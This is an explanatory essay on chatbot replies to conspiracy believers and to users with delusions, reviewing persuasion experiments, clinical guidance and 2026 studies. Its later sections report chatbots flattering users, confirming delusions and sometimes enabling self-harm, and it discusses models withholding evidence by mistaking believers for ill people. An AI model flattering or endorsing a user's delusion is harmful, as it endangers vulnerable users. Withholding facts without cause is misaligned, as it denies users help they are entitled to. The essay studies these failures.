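The reply that gives evidence once fits both the Model Spec and the research. If the user then asks why the photographs show no stars, the model can explain that the cameras were set for a brightly lit surface, so the exposures were too short to record stars. If the user still isn't convinced, the model can accept that and move on. Since the user has now heard the evidence, it would be fine for the model to add, as OpenAI recommended in 2024, that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

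An honest model would also confirm facts that seem to support the hoax theory. NASA probably did erase and reuse the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, although copies of the broadcast survive. If a user raises this, the model should confirm it and explain why it isn't evidence of a hoax. A model that put winning the argument first might leave it out, and a user who found out later would have good reason to distrust everything else it had said.

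Of the possible replies, a campaign of repeated, unrequested corrections raises the autonomy problem most sharply. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can return to a subject weeks later, and the October 2026 revision added guidance on how models should use those memories. OpenAI (2025) told models never to take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless someone had explicitly instructed them to, so a model may not start a campaign on the grounds that society would be better off with fewer conspiracy theories. No experiment has tested whether one would lower belief further or drive people away.

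The rules do less to ensure that the model gives any evidence. In the 2025 text, explaining that a theory has no factual support is "acceptable" but not required. A model that replied "The landings were real, and there is no evidence that NASA faked them" would have met the standard without mentioning the flag. Disagreement without evidence had only a small effect in *Just the Facts*. OpenAI could fix this by telling models to use specific facts to answer any reason a user gives for a belief.

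## Do the findings apply to people with delusions or in acute distress?

Believing that NASA faked the moon landing is a mistake about a public event, but someone who believes NASA faked it to send them a private warning may be ill. Nobody has tested whether a factual reply from a chatbot would help that person.

The researchers chose participants for the conspiracy experiments by how strongly they believed a theory, not by diagnosis, and do not seem to have measured delusions. A few participants may have had delusions, but the results don't show how they responded. The most unwell people probably never took part, because participants had to complete a survey of about half an hour, and the 2024 study excluded anyone whose first written answer was incoherent.

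### How a delusion differs from a conspiracy belief

DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). This definition alone doesn't separate people with delusions from conspiracy believers well. Nearly three quarters of the people who debated their theory in Study 1 of the 2024 experiments did not drop below the midpoint of the belief scale, and therapy can weaken some delusions.

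*Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?*, a literature review by Veling, Sizoo and colleagues (2022), found that people with a paranoid delusion are almost always the only target of the supposed plot and usually the only ones who believe in it, whereas conspiracy theorists think the plot affects many people and share their belief with a group. Delusions also draw more on unusual experiences, such as a changed sense of oneself or of reality. For example, a conspiracy theorist might say that vaccines contain tracking chips, while a woman with a delusion might say that she knows the neighbours have put a chip in her tooth because she can feel it humming.

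An AI can draw on a great deal of published evidence about vaccines, but in the case of the tooth, nobody has published a rebuttal about this person's neighbours. The AI could still suggest an ordinary explanation, as GPT-4 Turbo did for the supposed aliens in Miami, but the person would have to weigh that explanation against something they feel every day.

There is no sharp line between conspiracy beliefs and delusions. During the pandemic, many people believed that 5G masts or vaccines were part of a plot, and some people with psychotic disorders held the same beliefs as delusions. According to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, clinicians need to know how firmly a person holds such a belief, how much it occupies their mind and whether it stops them functioning. They learn little from asking how implausible it is. The review also reports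 that people prone to delusions are more likely to endorse pandemic conspiracy theories and slower to update their beliefs. The effect of a factual conversation may therefore shrink gradually as beliefs become more like delusions, even among people with no diagnosis.

Distress alone is a poor guide to whether someone is delusional. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* reports that depression and anxiety commonly accompany belief in many conspiracy theories, but that paranoid people can hold such theories without distress if they assume their friends agree. A believer's distress may therefore come from feeling alone in the belief rather than from a delusion. Psychiatrists also describe "delusion-like" beliefs, which fall short of delusions but which a clinician could easily mistake for them, according to *Pathological fixation on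 shared beliefs*.

Some philosophers doubt that illness is what separates delusions from conspiracy beliefs. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that neither generally comes from a fault in how people form beliefs. On this view, a delusion typically starts from a strange experience, and a conspiracy belief from mistrust of the usual sources of knowledge. Even if that is right, the two would still need different replies, because evidence about public events does not explain a strange experience.

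### Neither collude nor confront

Clinicians advise against both agreeing with a delusion and attacking it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guidance as "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges that the experience is real and frightening for the patient without endorsing the delusion, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and treatment.

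In acute care, psychiatrists ask what the patient believes and how it affects them, but are cautious about questioning whether it is true. Agreeing with a delusion may strengthen it, but confronting the patient may make them defensive and lead them to stop trusting the clinician. A good relationship helps keep people in treatment. This approach rests largely on clinical experience and on qualitative studies of what psychiatrists do, which are weaker evidence than a trial comparing blunt with cautious questioning.

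The guidance does not tell clinicians to avoid the subject. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, patient and therapist work together to understand the patient's experiences and consider less distressing explanations for them. *The long-term effectiveness of cognitive behavior therapy for psychosis* describes this work as taking place within a good relationship with the therapist. The recommended minimum is 16 sessions, according to Pike, Ambrosio and Ellett (2025), in *Brief psychological interventions for schizophrenia*. This is a third option besides factual challenge and gentle non-engagement, because the therapist discusses the belief without trying to argue the patient out of it.

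Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis has a small average effect on delusions. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2019), in *Corrigendum*, corrected their meta-analysis of 19 randomised trials. Right after therapy, delusions had improved more than under usual care (*d* = 0.27, from 13 trials). After an average of 47 weeks the advantage was 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.35, so it may have disappeared. The therapy did no better than other psychological treatments at either point. The 0.27 may also be too high, since Laws (2016), in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, pointed out that it almost halves after an adjustment for trials that researchers probably ran but never published.

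Newer therapies that target what keeps a delusion going seem to work better. *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 130 patients in England who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60 per cent conviction. Almost all were taking antipsychotic medication. Half had the Feeling Safe Programme, working with a psychologist on problems such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence. The others had befriending from the same psychologists, who listened sympathetically, chatted mostly about everyday topics and did not confront patients about their delusions.

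| Conviction in the delusion (0 to 100) | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 87 | 86 |
| After six months | 49 | 60 |
| After twelve months | 50 | 59 |
| Patients below 50 after six months | 51 per cent | 35 per cent |

At six months, conviction was 10.7 points lower in the Feeling Safe group after adjusting for differences at the start (confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). The differences in the share of patients with conviction below 50 and in conviction at twelve months could both be due to chance. Freeman and colleagues report an effect size of 0.86, but it is inflated, like the 2024 effect sizes, because everyone started with high conviction.

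The difference of 10.7 points is close to what the AI conversations achieved, but the treatment took an average of 19 sessions and about 20 hours, compared with 8.4 minutes. Its control group also received sympathetic company, whereas the control group in the AI experiments chatted about pets. Patients did change their minds in response to evidence, but it was mostly evidence they had gathered themselves. Only one of the 64 patients completed the module on reasoning, whereas 56 completed one in which they tested their fears directly. For example, a patient who thinks strangers are planning to attack him might go to a shop without his usual precautions and see what happens.

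Befriending is the closest thing in this research to gentle non-engagement, and conviction in that group fell by 27 points. This doesn't prove that befriending works, because the trial had no group that received only usual care, and some patients would have improved anyway. Still, the small change in the control groups of the conspiracy experiments is a poor guide to what regular, sympathetic company might do for someone with a delusion. But these patients were under psychiatric care and saw a trained person for months, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot would help by changing the subject.

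### What chatbots do when a user has a delusion

Four studies published in 2026 looked at how chatbots respond to delusional users. Three used invented users, and the fourth used real people's chat logs.

Aquilina and colleagues tested whether a user's delusion changes how a model responds to distress. They had an AI write 30 fictional characters based on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. Another AI then played these characters in 4,200 conversations with six models. Each conversation had 16 turns, and the character became steadily more distressed until it mentioned harming itself or others. In one version the character also had a delusion, for example that the chatbot was sentient, and in a matching version it did not.

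Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller open-weight models in 53 to 61 per cent. Some of the smaller models also suggested outside support less often when the character had a delusion. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested it in 37 per cent of its replies to characters who were only distressed, but in 8 per cent when they also had a delusion. When asked, the models recognised the distress almost as often in both versions, so a failure to notice it does not explain the difference.

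In the delusional conversations, models that had gone longer without questioning the character's premises were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44), while in the others they were slightly more likely to (0.26). Sympathy for the person's feelings was related to suggesting help in much the same way in both versions, so it did not distinguish the conversations that went wrong. These are only correlations, but they fit the clinical advice to accept a person's feelings without accepting the delusional belief.

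The study shows models agreeing with delusions, which could be harmful, but it can't show actual harm because the characters were not real people. It did not test whether challenging the characters would have made things worse. It also left out persecutory delusions, the kind that most resemble conspiracy theories.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how a long conversation about a delusion affects a model's later replies. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, which went along with him. The researchers then gave five other models the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, followed by the same worrying messages. Human raters gave each of 195 replies two scores from 0 to 3, one for risky behaviour,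 such as accepting the delusion, and one for safe behaviour, such as expressing concern or suggesting help.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 for risk and below 0.7 for safety. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 averaged below 0.3 for risk and about 2.4 for safety. The long conversation widened the gap. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2's fell, apparently because it treated Lee's earlier messages as signs that he was unwell.

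The safer models challenged the delusion while staying calm, expressing concern and suggesting that Lee seek help. When he asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as real and drafted a letter asking them for support. Claude Opus 4.5 was the warmest model when it had the whole conversation, though a few of its replies then slipped back into accepting parts of the delusion. Gemini often gave Lee safety advice without questioning his belief. For instance, it urged him to stay on his medication so that he could keep recording "glitches" in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues point out that such advice fails as soon as the person decides that the simulation demands something else.

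The researchers also suggest that a chatbot that suddenly reverses after months of agreement could leave a user feeling abandoned, and that the chatbot should admit its earlier mistakes. This is plausible but untested, because Lee could not be hurt. The scoring also can't show whether challenging the delusion helps, because the researchers counted doing so as safe behaviour from the start.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, again with an AI as the user. Research assistants typed half of these into the ordinary ChatGPT website, which other researchers rarely test. There, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, but it still flattered the user almost once per reply, more often than it pushed back. In August 2025 the developer version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten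 times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had reversed.

Kirgis and colleagues used 14 opening messages, some from a user with signs of psychosis or mania and others about vaccines, UFOs or control of the weather. It is especially important to separate these two groups here, because a good reply to a vaccine sceptic would contain evidence, while a good reply to someone in a manic episode might contain very little. In one of the vaccine conversations, ChatGPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, which is a bad reply to anyone. The study shows that the models reinforced beliefs, but it did not measure whether agreeing with users or challenging them caused harm.

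### The logs of 19 people

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 real users who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose relatives had reported it. Many of them came from a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. An AI labelled the messages using 28 categories. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, its labels matched the human majority in about 78 per cent of cases.

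About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots flattered the users or endorsed their ideas in most replies (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"), and sometimes dismissed evidence against the delusion. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged these thoughts or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10 per cent. One participant died by suicide.

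These users were harmed, and the chatbots agreed with them a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the models as offering endless reassurance without the pushback that a friend or therapist would give, which may well have made the users worse. But the researchers recruited people because they had been harmed and left out logs that showed no delusions, so they had no comparison group. The data would not include people whom a chatbot flattered just as much without ill effect, or people who gave up on a chatbot because it contradicted them. The logs therefore can't show how much of the harm came from agreement, and they provide no evidence about whether challenging users harms them.

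### How many users, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so that would be roughly 560,000 people. The true number could be quite different, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and some may come from people who are not ill.

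OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5. It estimated that the update cut replies that broke its guidelines by 65 per cent in difficult mental health conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies in such conversations, and on an automated test the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent. These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standards, but they measure the model's replies, not their effect on the people who read them. The clinicians also agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about which replies were good.

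One of OpenAI's examples is a user who is terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The recommended reply acknowledges the fear and then plainly contradicts the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It explains that stress can make ordinary things feel threatening, suggests a breathing exercise and encourages the user to talk to a doctor or someone they trust. This is firmer than the Model Spec's example of a distressed person who thinks newscasters are targeting them, where the reply gives no reasons. It still differs greatly from the debunking conversations, because it contradicts the belief in a few short sentences and mostly tries to calm the person and direct them to help.

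### Mistaking one kind of user for the other

The conspiracy experiments give no reason to think that a page of rebuttal would help someone in psychosis. Even trained therapists produce only modest changes in delusions over many sessions, and they seldom do it by listing facts. The experiments weren't about people in acute distress without delusions either. Someone who mentions a conspiracy theory while thinking about suicide needs help with the suicidal thoughts first.

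The clinical advice on delusions does not apply to ordinary conspiracy believers. Clinicians question delusions gently to protect the relationship that treatment depends on. Ordinary believers have no such relationship with a chatbot, and in the experiments most of them finished a conversation that contradicted them, with little sign that it strengthened their belief. The research on delusions provides no evidence that ordinary believers should be shielded from facts.

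A chatbot that mistakes an ordinary believer for someone who is ill withholds the evidence most likely to change their mind. Suggesting that they see a clinician instead may seem to confirm a theory in which the authorities dismiss anyone who asks questions as mad. These harms are moderate but could affect a great many people.

The opposite mistake is for a chatbot to treat a person in psychosis as a debating partner. This affects fewer people but can be far worse. The chatbot may keep them awake arguing when they need sleep, and may miss signs that they are in danger. A long argument also keeps their attention on the delusion. They might then turn to another chatbot that agrees with them, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

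Even a good classifier for psychosis would mostly flag people who don't have it, because psychosis is rare. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. At OpenAI's estimated rate, 700 in a million users would have such signs, and the test would flag 630 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 others, so only 6 per cent of the people flagged would have signs of psychosis or mania. Real classifiers can be much worse. When Aquilina and colleagues had models check for delusions before replying, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly found them in 62 per cent of messages from characters who were only distressed, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages.

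How sure a model needs to be that a user is unwell should therefore depend on what it does next. It needs little evidence to ask how someone is sleeping, since a well person loses nothing by answering. It should need much more than an unusual opinion before withholding facts or suggesting psychiatric care. When a user says that vaccines contain tracking chips, the model can explain why they don't. If the user replies that they can feel theirs transmitting and haven't slept for three days, the model should stop adding evidence about vaccines and attend to the person, without agreeing that the chip is there.
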